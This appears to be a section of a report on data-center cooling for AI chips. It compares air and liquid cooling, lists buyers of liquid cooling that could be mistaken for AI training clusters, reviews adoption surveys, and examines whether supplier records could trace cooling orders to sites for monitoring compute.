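Some Blackwell systems are also air-cooled. The 72-GPU racks need liquid cooling, but Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 on eight-GPU boards, and server makers build air-cooled machines around them. Nvidia's own air-cooled B200 server draws up to about 14 kW, so a rack of three stays below the roughly 50 kW at which air cooling becomes impractical.

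Air-cooled machines take up more room. Supermicro fits up to 64 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs into an air-cooled rack and 256 into a liquid-cooled one. Air-cooled eight-GPU servers also connect fewer GPUs over NVLink's fast copper links, with eight per server compared with 72 in a liquid-cooled GB200 rack.

### What air cooling costs in power and speed

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two servers with eight H100s each. One had cold plates on its GPUs and CPUs, and four fans to cool everything else. The other had eight fans and no cold plates. Both passed their heat to the same loop of 20°C chilled water, the air-cooled server through a rear-door heat exchanger.

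The team first ran GPU Burn, a program that keeps GPUs as busy as possible, for two hours. They ran it in double precision, a 64-bit number format that suits scientific simulation but that AI training rarely needs. They then fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The last two rows of the table are averages over those models. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second.

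| Measurement | Liquid-cooled | Air-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPU temperature under load | 41 to 50°C | 54 to 72°C |
| Server power when idle | 1.78 kW | 2.17 kW |
| Server power in GPU Burn | 6.99 kW | 8.16 kW |
| Speed per GPU in GPU Burn | 54 teraflops | 46 teraflops |
| Server power in fine-tuning | 5.15 kW | 6.32 kW |
| Speed per GPU in fine-tuning | 36.5 teraflops | 36.4 teraflops |

The liquid-cooled GPUs were 17 percent faster in GPU Burn. Latif and colleagues think cooler chips could run at higher clock speeds, but they did not record clock speeds to confirm this.

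Almost none of that advantage appeared in real training. The team also trained three models that work with video and text, and across all eight models the liquid-cooled GPUs calculated only 0.3 percent faster on average. Training times fell by 1.4 percent, but most of that came from two video models that kept the GPUs only about 60 percent busy. Those two models produced the least heat, so cooling probably doesn't explain the difference. The servers had different CPUs, which might explain it. The team did not repeat the runs.

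The saving in power is more convincing. During fine-tuning, the liquid-cooled server drew 1.17 kW less, or almost 19 percent. The GPUs account for only 0.16 kW of this, and the fans probably account for most of the rest. The two CPU models differ by just 80 watts in rated power, too little to explain the gap. These measurements exclude the chillers, pumps and other cooling equipment outside the servers.

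Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment, yet the results give H100 buyers little reason to insist on liquid cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 such servers, so at this rate air cooling would add about 15 MW to a total of around 130 MW. That is a substantial amount of extra power, but a company with empty air-cooled halls might accept it to start training months earlier.

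### Amazon's air-cooled campuses

Amazon's air-cooled New Carlisle campus in Indiana is the largest AI cluster known to do without liquid cooling. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first 16 buildings have 910 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 686,000 H100s. In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana.

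Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, identify three AWS campuses with a combined IT capacity of over 1.3 gigawatts, all meant for Anthropic's training. They describe the buildings as identical to the cloud data centers AWS was building five years earlier. Amazon cites its data centers in St. Joseph County, where New Carlisle is, as an example of cooling with outside air instead of water. Cooling orders for these training clusters would look like those for an ordinary Amazon cloud site.

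Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, argue that Amazon's choice is deliberate, not a sign that it has fallen behind. Repeating a proven design avoids the delays of a new one. AWS can also use any hall for either general-purpose servers or Trainium chips, so it doesn't have to predict years in advance how much of each it will need.

Their third argument is that liquid cooling can leave less power for computers. Many new data centers use one central water loop for both their air handlers and their liquid-cooled racks, and keep it at 25 to 30°C or colder. Such a site needs chillers on the hottest days, which raises its peak PUE from about 1.2 to about 1.5. With a 100 MW grid connection, an air-cooled site could run 83 MW of computers and the liquid-cooled one only 67 MW. This comparison is unfavorable to liquid cooling, because a site with a separate warm-water loop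 could avoid most of that refrigeration. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that many builders hesitate to commit a whole building to liquid cooling.

Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, comes in air-cooled racks of 32 chips and liquid-cooled racks of 72. AWS links racks in pairs to make systems of 64 or 144 chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* confirms both sizes. In the larger system, cold plates cool the Trainium chips, the general-purpose processors and the switches that connect the chips, while fans cool the memory, storage and network cards.

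In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips that AWS installed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version of the system, because too few data halls were ready for liquid cooling. They thought the larger, liquid-cooled version would be clearly better only for serving models with more than about 4 trillion parameters. If they were right, the number of air-cooled AI chips was still growing quickly in 2026.

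New Carlisle may be starting to adopt liquid cooling. In June 2026, satellite images showed cooling equipment under construction around buildings 17 and 18, which Epoch AI estimates were operating by October. The equipment might serve liquid-cooled racks or only chill air for denser air-cooled ones. Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings, filled with Trainium3 chips, to open around March 2028.

### Liquid-cooled racks in air-cooled halls

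An operator can also put liquid-cooled racks in an ordinary hall by using liquid-to-air CDUs, which need no facility water. Engineers often call these units sidecars. Each is a cabinet near the rack, where fans blow room air across a radiator full of warm coolant and so release the heat into the room.

A sidecar moves heat from a crowded rack into the room's air, and the hall's air cooling still has to remove it. This takes as much air as before, but the air can pass through a wide radiator instead of the narrow gaps between circuit boards. The hall's total cooling capacity stays the same, so a hall with 10 MW of air cooling could hold 1,250 company racks of 8 kW but only about 77 GB200 racks.

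Amazon built a system of this kind, the In-Row Heat Exchanger, for its GB200 racks. TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech* reports that the exchanger needs no changes to AWS's existing infrastructure. Dave Brown, a vice president at AWS, said that commercial alternatives would take up too much floor space or use much more water, and could not supply enough cooling for a company of AWS's size.

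According to Amazon, its engineers took their liquid cooling system from a whiteboard design to a prototype in four months and delivered the first production unit 11 months later. They also designed their own coolant distribution unit. Dave Klusas, who manages AWS's cooling systems, says the company can add liquid cooling where it needs it and avoid the expense elsewhere.

Other large companies have used the same approach. In 2023, Microsoft introduced the "sidekick", a radiator cabinet that stands beside racks of its Maia 100 AI chips. Meta places similar cabinets beside GB200 racks so that the racks can run in air-cooled halls. Smaller buyers can get sidecars from server makers such as Supermicro.

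Patel and colleagues call sidecars inefficient, and a company planning a new building for AI would usually do better to pipe water to the racks. Sidecars are most useful to a company that has spare air-cooled space and wants to install dense racks quickly.

The rack supplier's records would reveal liquid cooling at such a site, because the operator still needs cold plates, pumps and coolant. But a building permit or satellite image might show nothing new, because the hall has no new water pipes and its outdoor plant can stay the same. Amazon's custom equipment is even harder to detect, because the orders need not go through the usual CDU makers.

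### Will misses become rarer?

Nvidia's Rubin generation of GPUs has no air-cooled option. Nvidia lists four Rubin products: a 72-GPU rack, two eight-GPU boards that differ in their general-purpose processors, and a four-GPU system for scientific computing. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, says that every Rubin system uses direct liquid cooling and that none has an air-cooled version.

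Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists the eight-GPU Rubin server's power as about 24 kW, while Latif and colleagues give a rating of 10.2 kW for an eight-GPU H100 server. 2CRSi describes the Rubin server as two rack units high, compared with eight for a typical air-cooled H100 server, so it gives off about nine times as much heat per rack unit.

Some Rubin servers still contain fans. ASUS's *Stay Cool, Scale Fast* describes one that cools its two Intel processors with air but still needs liquid-cooled cold plates for its GPUs.

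| Chip | Air-cooled form | Liquid-cooled form |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | eight-GPU server | eight-GPU server |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | eight-GPU server | eight-GPU server or 72-GPU rack |
| Nvidia Rubin | none | eight-GPU server or 72-GPU rack |
| Amazon Trainium2 | rack of 32 chips | none |
| Amazon Trainium3 | rack of 32 chips | rack of 72 chips |

Observers who can see cold plate orders should therefore miss fewer clusters as Rubin spreads. Those who rely on building permits or satellite images may improve less, because operators can connect Rubin servers to sidecars. Amazon can also keep adding air-cooled Trainium3 racks, and Nvidia still offers Blackwell boards alongside Rubin.

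Air-cooled chips that are already running could remain useful for years. One Rubin GPU is about 8.8 times as fast as an H100, by Nvidia's figures for 8-bit calculations, so a 24 kW Rubin server can replace almost nine H100 servers rated at about 90 kW in total. This gives operators with limited power a strong reason to replace H100s, but those with spare power can keep running chips they have already paid for.

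Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years. On that schedule, H100s bought in 2023 and 2024 would stay in use until about 2028 to 2030, and Trainium2 chips bought in 2025 and 2026 until about 2030 to 2032. These accounting periods don't measure how long chips last, and a shortage of computing power could keep old chips in use for longer.

Efficiency matters less to someone trying to hide a cluster. The American export rule of November 2026 begins to apply at about 760 H100s, which would fill 95 air-cooled servers. Two servers in a rack would draw about 20 kW, which is normal for a modern cloud hall, so the cluster would fit in 48 racks without liquid cooling.

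### How much new capacity uses liquid?

There is no published figure for the share of new frontier-scale AI capacity that is liquid-cooled, but Epoch AI's site estimates allow a rough guess. New Carlisle, Abilene, Horinger, Omaha, Prometheus, Fairwater Atlanta and the two Colossus sites have a combined IT power of about 5.2 gigawatts. New Carlisle's first 16 buildings make up 18 percent of this, so if all the rest were liquid-cooled, the share would be 82 percent.

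The true liquid-cooled share at these sites could be lower, because some of the others may contain air-cooled racks. Across all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, the same 16 buildings make up only about 6 percent of IT power, but the list includes other Amazon sites that may also use air. Probably 75 to 90 percent of new frontier-scale capacity, measured by IT power, has liquid cooling at the chip. This range is a judgment based on a few large sites, and one more big air-cooled campus could put the real figure below 75 percent.

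By the same estimate, a search for liquid cooling would miss 10 to 25 percent of this capacity. Much of the missed capacity probably belongs to Amazon, so the absence of a liquid-cooling order is weak evidence that a new Amazon building isn't for AI. It is much stronger evidence at a large new site whose owner mainly buys Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

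## Who else buys liquid cooling?

Supercomputing centers, bitcoin miners, a few cloud companies and landlords still looking for tenants all buy liquid cooling. Their orders can cause false alarms, but most of them need far less cooling than the largest AI sites do. The main exceptions are bitcoin mines and data centers that serve finished AI models.

### Supercomputers

Government and university supercomputers have the most in common with AI clusters. Many scientific simulations, like AI training, run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so builders pack the hot chips tightly together and cool them with cold plates. Davis (2025) describes AI as supercomputing in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*.

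The world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, has no GPUs. It kept first place in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that it draws 42.2 MW and has about 13.8 million cores, with 304 on each processor, or about 45,400 processors. Each processor draws about 690 watts, almost as much as an H100, so the processors alone would give off about 31 MW of heat.

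*China's LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* (Mujtaba) describes LineShine's liquid cooling system as the largest in the world. That is hard to believe, since several AI campuses give off more than ten times as much heat.

It is less obvious whether LineShine should count as a false alarm. Tom's Hardware describes its processors as designed for both AI and scientific work. It also reports that China has built several machines without GPUs for both purposes, largely because American export rules keep it from buying enough of them. Each processor has a peak speed of 960 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so Epoch AI's formula gives:

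45,400 × 960 × 10¹² ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 22,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 29 times the 760 or so H100s at which the American export rule of November 2026 begins to apply. In 16-bit arithmetic, also common in training, LineShine matches only about 11,000 H100s. Each of its processors also has just 32 gigabytes of fast memory, against 80 for an H100, so it would probably train models more slowly than either figure suggests. Even so, it could train a sizable model, and an observer would be wrong to dismiss it for having no GPUs.

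The next three machines on the list, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, are American. IT Brief UK reports that all three use HPE's liquid-cooled designs. Because they contain accelerators, an observer would be right to flag them as having AI chips, but mostly wrong to flag them as AI training clusters.

Supercomputers are small compared with the largest AI sites. The five fastest together draw roughly 150 MW, less than a fifth of the IT power of OpenAI's Abilene campus. New ones are also rare. Xinhua reports that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November TOP500 list were new, the fewest ever, and TOP500 (2026) found no change in the top ten since June. An order for more than 40 MW of liquid cooling is therefore unlikely to be for a scientific machine.

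The list is incomplete because owners choose whether to submit their machines. It includes only 18 systems in China, compared with 163 in the United States, and a secret weapons laboratory would have good reason to stay off it. Some listed machines are companies' AI clusters, so counting every entry as a false alarm would overstate the problem.

### Ordinary cloud servers

The French company OVHcloud has water-cooled its servers since 2003. Most of them are ordinary machines that run websites and company software. OVHcloud uses water to save electricity and avoid refrigeration, not because its racks are too dense for air cooling, so it is an exception to the rule that cold plates indicate dense racks. It also uses dry coolers, and an observer who took a lack of chillers as a sign of AI would mistake its sites for AI clusters.

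OVHcloud runs about half a million servers. If each draws 200 watts, they use about 100 MW in total, spread over more than 40 data centers. The average site would then draw around 2.5 MW, too little to be confused with a frontier AI cluster. OVHcloud also designs and builds its own servers and cooling, so its orders might be for copper and pumps instead of finished cold plates.

The largest American cloud companies have mostly cooled their general-purpose servers with air. If one of them used liquid cooling for those servers, as OVHcloud does, its equipment orders could be as large as those for an AI campus.

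China may be producing more cases like OVHcloud. Tom's Hardware's *China’s AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* describes pressure on Chinese operators from hotter chips and from national targets for power usage effectiveness (PUE). Those targets could lead an operator to buy liquid cooling for servers that air could cool.

Tom's Hardware says liquid cooling improves efficiency by reducing the load on fans and allowing warmer coolant. Only the warmer coolant clearly helps a data center meet a PUE target, because removing server fans tends to raise PUE.

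There is no good public figure for how many megawatts of ordinary Chinese servers are liquid-cooled. AI accounts for a lot of the demand. China's industry ministry counts 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips, which would together draw more than 500 MW if each chip and its supporting equipment used about as much power as an H100. Knowing the customer wouldn't always separate the two kinds of demand. The cooling supplier Envicool, for example, sells to Alibaba and Tencent, which both run ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

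### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward, using data centers full of chips that can't do anything else. These mines can't be used to train AI, but one can give off as much heat as a very large AI site. Riot Platforms' mine in Rockdale, Texas, draws 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

Much of that mine is air-cooled, but in 2021 Riot announced 200 MW of immersion cooling there, nearly five times the power of LineShine. In immersion cooling, whole machines sit in tanks of a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The tanks need pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor plant but no cold plates. Some newer mining machines do have cold plates, so an order for cold plates doesn't rule out a mine.

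SatVu, a British company, released a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale at 3.5-meter resolution. The company says the image shows which rooftop chillers and transformers are working and which are idle. Such images could help establish whether a site is running, but heat from a mining chip looks the same as heat from a GPU.

Backup power is a better way to tell mines from AI sites. A mine can shut down when electricity is scarce and lose only the income from those hours, so it has little use for backup generators. *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* (Morgan, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) reports that mining companies' AI buildings are closer to traditional data centers, with backup power and some spare equipment, largely because their clients require it. A large site with plenty of cooling but no generators is therefore more likely to be a mine. This clue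 is becoming less reliable, since some of the largest AI sites also lack generators for their full load.

The buyer's name is also becoming a less reliable sign of what the cooling is for. Morgan and colleagues report that some bitcoin mining companies now compete with traditional landlords for AI tenants, so a miner's order could be for mining or for AI.

### Halls without a tenant

A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. It often has to choose the cooling before it knows who those customers will be. Read and Schulz (2023) argue in *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* for preparing halls for liquid cooling early. They write for Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, which sells space in such halls.

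Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (Donnellan et al., 2026) reports that 52 percent of the data centers surveyed had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past year, and about 70 percent planned to do so in the next. But only 24 percent had even one rack of 30 kW or more. At least a quarter of the facilities therefore seem to have new or upgraded high-density space but no racks of 30 kW or more.

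Some operators probably count 15 or 20 kW as high density, a load that air can cool. Other halls may be waiting for tenants. The survey doesn't separate these explanations, and it counts halls without giving their power, so it can't show how many megawatts of liquid cooling are unused.

A landlord can install pipes, pumps and coolant distribution units (CDUs) in an empty hall, but the cold plates arrive later, inside the tenant's servers. CDUs without a matching order for liquid-cooled racks therefore suggest a hall built on speculation, although the tenant may have bought the racks separately, which is normal in colocation.

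A speculative hall may stop being a false alarm once it fills up, because the tenant could use it to train AI models. The tenant could also serve models or run high-frequency trading, which Schulz lists as another use for GPU clusters. The landlord may not know which of these to expect when it orders the equipment.

### Company data centers

The Uptime Institute's surveys are the best public evidence on how many ordinary operators use liquid cooling. They cover direct liquid cooling, which includes both cold plates and immersion. *Direct liquid cooling bubbles to the surface* (Simon, 2022) estimated that about 85 percent of company IT operations did not use it at all. In two consecutive Uptime surveys, 22 percent of operators used it (Uptime Institute, 2023, 2024).

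Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) gives the same figure for the share of 512 operators who ticked direct liquid cooling on a list of the cooling types they used. But Uptime's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) gives 18 percent of 388 respondents to the same survey. Chance alone could move either figure by about four percentage points in samples of this size, so "around a fifth" is the most precise estimate the evidence supports. Uptime's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026) had 1,034 respondents, but Uptime reserves the results for subscribers, and there is no public figure for 2026.

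Most of these users cool little of their equipment with liquid. In 2024, nearly half used liquid cooling in less than a tenth of their racks, and 30 percent used it in only a few servers. Just 5 percent had a data center that relied mainly on liquid cooling, which is about 1 percent of all the organizations surveyed, or only about five respondents.

Davis names engineering simulation as an older niche for liquid cooling. IBM also sold water-cooled mainframes, the large central computers that many banks use for transactions, decades before anyone built an AI cluster. A mainframe fills a few cabinets and draws tens of kilowatts, so even a bank with several would need less cooling than one rack of 72 AI chips.

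Ordinary software appears more important than this in the answers to Uptime's question about dense racks. In spring 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which applications were behind the densest equipment in their data centers, allowing more than one answer.

| Application | Share of operators citing it |
|---|---|
| Company software, such as databases | 59% |
| Scientific and engineering computing | 27% |
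| Virtual desktops | 22% |
| Mainframe workloads | 21% |
| Training generative AI | 21% |
| Serving generative AI | 21% |

In most of these buildings, even the densest rack draws less than 30 kW, which air can cool. A company whose densest rack draws 12 kW and runs a database would count towards the 59 percent even if it owned no cold plates. Above 50 kW, where liquid becomes hard to avoid, supercomputing and AI training were the leading uses. The survey is therefore weak evidence that ordinary company software produces large orders for liquid cooling.

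### What the surveys can't count

As with the rack-density figures, every answer in these surveys counts equally, whatever the size of the organization or building. This could explain why the share of liquid cooling users stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 while AI companies built enormous liquid-cooled sites. An organization that already used liquid cooling could add a gigawatt more without changing the percentage. The surveys also include few companies that build on that scale. Cloud, hosting and online software providers made up 6 percent of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey, while companies that run their own data centers made up 53 percent.

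The surveys are better at showing what a randomly chosen operator does. Hundreds of ordinary users could place an order for one or two CDUs, but very few of them could place one for 50 MW. Ignoring small orders would remove most company data centers from an observer's list, along with any small AI clusters.

### Sites that serve AI models

Data centers that run finished models contain AI chips, so they are false alarms only for someone looking for training. For that observer, they are probably the largest type of false alarm, measured by power.

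Serving models is becoming a more common reason for dense racks. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 14 percent of operators cited it, and by 2026 the share had risen to 21 percent, catching up with training. These figures count facilities, so they don't show how AI companies divide their computing power between training and serving.

Nvidia sells its liquid-cooled 72-GPU racks for both training and serving, though many small systems do fit Davis's 2025 description of serving as running on less powerful hardware than training. *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* forecasts that air cooling will remain mainly in lower-density serving. It reports that analysts expect more operators to adopt liquid even there, but more slowly than for training.

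The eight large AI sites compared earlier have about 4.3 gigawatts of IT power, excluding New Carlisle's air-cooled buildings. If only a quarter of that served models, serving would account for more than a gigawatt, about seven times the power of the world's five fastest supercomputers combined. The quarter is an assumption, and the real share probably changes from month to month as companies move chips between training and serving.

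Location is a weak clue to whether a liquid-cooled hall trains models or serves them. Morgan and colleagues expect serving to be more spread out than training, with some of it close to users, where responses arrive faster. A hall in a large city might therefore be more likely to serve models than one in a remote area with cheap power. But Morgan and colleagues also expect the big public clouds to do some of the serving, and a user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice the extra few hundredths of a second it takes to reach a distant site.

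The table compares what an observer might see from each class of buyer.

| Buyer | Resemblance to an AI cluster's order | Possible way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing center | cold plates, CDUs and dense racks | rarely above 40 MW, and often public |
| Cloud company with ordinary servers | cold plates and dry coolers | many more racks for the same heat |
| Bitcoin mine | pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor plant | few backup generators |
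| Colocation company | CDUs and pipework | no cold plates before a tenant arrives |
| Company data center | small CDUs | size of the order |
| AI-serving site | everything | nothing in the cooling equipment |

### Is liquid cooling spreading to ordinary servers?

False alarms would become more common if ordinary data centers adopted liquid cooling. Uptime Institute's *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche* (2026), a January opinion piece, predicts they won't. It argues that operators still use liquid cooling overwhelmingly where air cooling is no longer practical, and that manufacturers have focused on the hottest AI hardware while doing little about the operational problems that put off other operators.

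Davis explains that a bank or retailer can lose money as soon as its systems fail. A training run earns nothing while it runs, and engineers can restart it from a saved checkpoint if some servers fail. AI builders can therefore accept a cooling system whose failure stops several servers at once, but a bank might not.

Spare equipment solves much of this problem in an air-cooled hall, because if one air handler stops, the others can keep the room cool. Davis considers it uneconomical or impractical to duplicate the path that carries coolant to each server. Operators of liquid-cooled racks also have less time to react to a failure. If a 130 kW rack and its nearby pipes held 50 liters of coolant, and the heat exchanger failed, the coolant would warm by about 6°C every ten seconds. An ordinary rack would heat up more slowly, but Davis lists shorter survival on battery power as a concern for business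 users too.

Software can make such failures less serious by moving work to other servers, as cloud companies routinely do. Few companies do this in their own data centers, and rewriting old applications to allow it is expensive. Davis adds that some companies may avoid moving their applications onto fewer, more powerful servers, because a single failure would then interrupt more of their work. Companies that are unsure how dense their racks will be tend to plan for low density, since unused floor space is usually a smaller financial risk than unused power or cooling capacity.

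Rising processor power makes liquid cooling more attractive, particularly in thin servers, but does not yet force most companies to use it. General-purpose processors can draw as much as 690 watts, as LineShine's do, but those in most company servers use much less. A 500-watt processor, near the top of the range for ordinary servers in 2025, could stay below 85°C in 25°C air with a thermal resistance of 0.12 degrees per watt. That is easier to achieve than the 0.086 needed for an air-cooled H100, which server makers have already met with bulky heat sinks.

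Saving energy is another reason to buy liquid cooling. McKinsey's *Keeping cool in the data age* puts the possible energy saving over air cooling at more than 27 percent. In the tests by Latif and colleagues described earlier, liquid-cooled H100 servers used almost 19 percent less power during training than air-cooled ones. An ordinary server might save less, because it needs less fan cooling.

Operators don't seem to be buying liquid cooling mainly for environmental sustainability. In Uptime's 2025 survey, only 22 percent named it as a main driver, the lowest share since Uptime began collecting these figures in 2021. Dense racks were the most common driver, at 69 percent. Uptime thinks regulation is more likely than the cost of electricity or water to change these priorities. China's efficiency targets are a test of that idea, and Donnellan and colleagues expect laws in countries such as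 Germany to have a weaker effect.

Some landlords also install liquid cooling before they need it so that their halls can take any server. 451 Research (2026), in a report that the chipmaker AMD distributes, finds that many organizations combine liquid and air cooling. Amazon, however, keeps its halls air-cooled partly for flexibility, so that it can fill them with either ordinary servers or its own AI chips.

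Morgan and colleagues, who also work for 451 Research, think that denser servers, better products and environmental benefits may finally lead to broad adoption of liquid cooling. Their main evidence comes from 100 companies that use only air cooling in their primary data center and were surveyed about when they planned to add liquid cooling.

| Plan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 13% | 21% |
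| In 2 to 4 years | 31% | 25% |
| In the next 5 years | 12% | 12% |
| No plans | 44% | 42% |

The rise from 13 to 21 percent, which Morgan and colleagues emphasize, could easily be due to chance with samples this small. The share with any plan at all rose by only two points, so the survey suggests that some companies have brought their plans forward, rather than that many more companies have become interested.

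Operators also tend to fall behind on their plans. If 13 percent of the operators without liquid cooling in 2024 had installed it within a year, the share of users in Uptime's survey should have risen by about ten points, but it did not rise. The two surveys sampled different groups, so this is not a strict test, but it is a reason to discount companies' stated plans.

Uptime's forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 2022, Simon wrote that conditions would soon favor widespread use of direct liquid cooling, and that it might become essential. Uptime's more cautious view in 2026 fits the survey results better, at least for companies that run their own data centers.

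Those results are less reassuring about the largest clouds, which the surveys barely cover. Davis thinks the ordinary workloads best suited to dense, liquid-cooled racks are the most "cloud-like", because software can move them when the cooling fails. OVHcloud, a cloud company, already runs ordinary servers with liquid cooling. If a much larger cloud company did the same, it could create more false alarms above 50 MW than thousands of banks and retailers, even if Uptime is right about everyone else.

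## Can an order be traced to a site and a use?

An observer who learns of an order for 58 CDUs, enough for a 100 MW AI site, still has to find out who placed it and where the units are going. Suppliers have some of the answers in their sales, shipping and service records. How much those records would help depends partly on the number of suppliers.

### Who makes the equipment?

Three specialists led liquid cooling sales in 2023, according to Dell'Oro Group's *CoolIT Systems, Boyd, and Motivair Lead Nascent Market in 2023* (2024). Larger companies have since bought all three and some of their smaller rivals. Ayaan Patel's *The race to own liquid cooling for data centres* (2026) describes most of the deals in the table. Ecolab (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of CoolIT, and EconoTimes' *Dell’Oro Projects Data-Center Liquid-Cooling Sales Near $30 Billion by 2030* (2026) gives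 the same date for that purchase.

| Supplier | Current owner | Owner's main business | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivair | Schneider Electric | electrical and data center equipment | controlling stake, 2024 |
| Boyd's thermal business | Eaton | electrical equipment | $9.5 billion, closed March 2026 |
| CoolIT | Ecolab | water treatment and hygiene | about $4.75 billion, closed July 2026 |
| LiquidStack | Trane | air conditioning | closed March 2026 |
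| Chilldyne | Daikin | air conditioning | 2025 |

Vertiv has overtaken the liquid cooling specialists. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) ranks it first, and CoolIT, nVent and Boyd also hold strong shares. Vertiv has bought Strategic Thermal Labs, which engineers cold plates, so it has expertise at both ends of the coolant loop.

Envicool is among the best-known Chinese suppliers. Its customers include Nvidia and the Chinese cloud companies mentioned earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Dozens of other Chinese companies have announced plans to expand into liquid cooling.

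### Would a few companies' records be enough?

Estimates of market share differ widely because analysts define the market differently. GII Korea's *세계의 냉각 분배 유닛 시장*, a Korean listing for a market report, puts Vertiv's share of world CDU sales in 2024 at 22.4 percent, the largest of any company. Global Market Insights puts Vertiv's share of the whole liquid cooling market in 2025 at 11.3 percent, and the combined share of the top five companies at 35 percent.

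These figures set a minimum for how many companies an investigator would have to ask. If no CDU maker has more than 22.4 percent of sales, three can cover at most about 67 percent, so covering 80 percent takes at least four. By the broader estimate, the four companies alongside Vertiv average about 5.9 percent each, and no company outside the top five can have a larger share than that. Getting from 35 to 80 percent would take at least eight more companies, or 13 in all. The real numbers are probably higher, since both calculations assume that the remaining companies are as large as possible.

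Patel reports that Boyd's thermal business, which Eaton bought, expected $1.5 billion of liquid cooling sales in 2026. EconoTimes reports that Dell'Oro's latest estimate for the whole market that year is more than $12 billion. On these figures, even one of the biggest suppliers would have at most about an eighth of the market.

It is less clear whether the market is becoming more or less concentrated. Most of the acquisitions gave a company a new owner without merging two rivals. Ecolab, a water treatment company, had no comparable hardware of its own, so the CoolIT deal did not reduce the number of CDU makers. New makers are also entering the market. Dell'Oro Group singles out Aaon for its rapid growth, which came from making highly customized equipment for the largest cloud companies. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has published a specification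 for a 2 MW CDU called Project Deschutes, which should make it easier for other manufacturers to enter.

Patel expects customers to prefer complete cooling systems, which would eventually leave fewer and larger suppliers. Intelligent Data Centres reports some consolidation in the wider data center cooling market, where the top five and top ten companies increased their combined share in 2023. But the number of credible CDU makers still seems to be growing.

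Buyers are more concentrated than sellers. MarketsandMarkets attributes 77 percent of the CDU market's value in 2025 to hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that mostly belong to big cloud companies. Asking a few of those companies about their purchases might therefore cover more equipment than asking a few suppliers about their sales, although analysts already know these companies' sites better than those of other buyers.

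Market share matters much less if the buyer is trying to hide. Inspectors who could read the records of suppliers with 80 percent of all sales would see most ordinary purchases, but a government with a secret site could buy from another supplier, even a small one. At the output CoolIT advertises, 58 CDUs are about four days' production, and a factory with a tenth of that output could build them in six weeks.

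No single government could compel all the suppliers to cooperate, either. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Coolant Distribution Units Market* lists leading CDU makers from at least nine places, including the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, Poland and Sweden.

### Following one order

For a company building a 100 MW site of GB200 racks, cooling purchases begin with the chip maker, which tests parts and approves the ones that server makers may use. CoolIT, for example, has designed custom equipment for Nvidia and AMD, according to BSM Magazine's *Ecolab Agrees to Acquire CoolIT for $4.75 Billion*. An investigator can use an approved-parts list to see which suppliers to ask, but the list covers models of equipment and not individual sales. IBM's published list for its rear-door heat exchangers, for instance, directs European customers to the supplier Coolcentric and gives the sizes of the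 available CDUs.

The server maker orders cold plates, usually for a whole production run that will serve many customers. The cold-plate maker ships them to the server factory and may never learn where the finished racks go. The server maker knows each rack's buyer and delivery address, but that address could belong to an integrator.

According to Roland Berger's *Power not GPUs is the limiting factor for AI data centers*, operators or their contractors used to buy chillers, pumps and distribution units separately and assemble the system on site. Cold plates and manifolds now arrive inside the racks, so the parts most specific to AI appear in the server maker's records instead of the construction contractor's.

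The contractor still buys most of the building's equipment. Its engineers need the heat load, flow and water temperature to choose the CDUs, and the address to design the pipework. They may not know who will use the computers, since a developer can sign the contract through a subsidiary with an uninformative name. If the contractor buys through a distributor, the CDU maker might know only the distributor's name and the number of units.

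Someone also has to flush the pipes, fill them with coolant and test the system before the servers can run. Vertiv bought PurgeRite to do this work, and Ecolab already serves more than 1,000 data centers. Their technicians visit the site, so they know where it is and can see how much equipment is running. According to Patel, suppliers hope to earn recurring revenue from coolant treatment, monitoring and repairs. If they succeed, CDU sellers will more often know where their units ended up. The recent acquisitions might therefore make equipment easier to trace, even if they don't reduce the number of suppliers.

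The table shows what each party would typically know. Contracts vary, and a large customer can insist on more secrecy.

| Party | Location | Cooling load | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | sometimes | of each rack | often, for large customers |
| Cold-plate maker | server factory only | of each chip | rarely |
| Server maker | delivery address | of the racks it sold | usually the buyer |
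| CDU maker | if it delivers or services the units | capacity of the units | sometimes |
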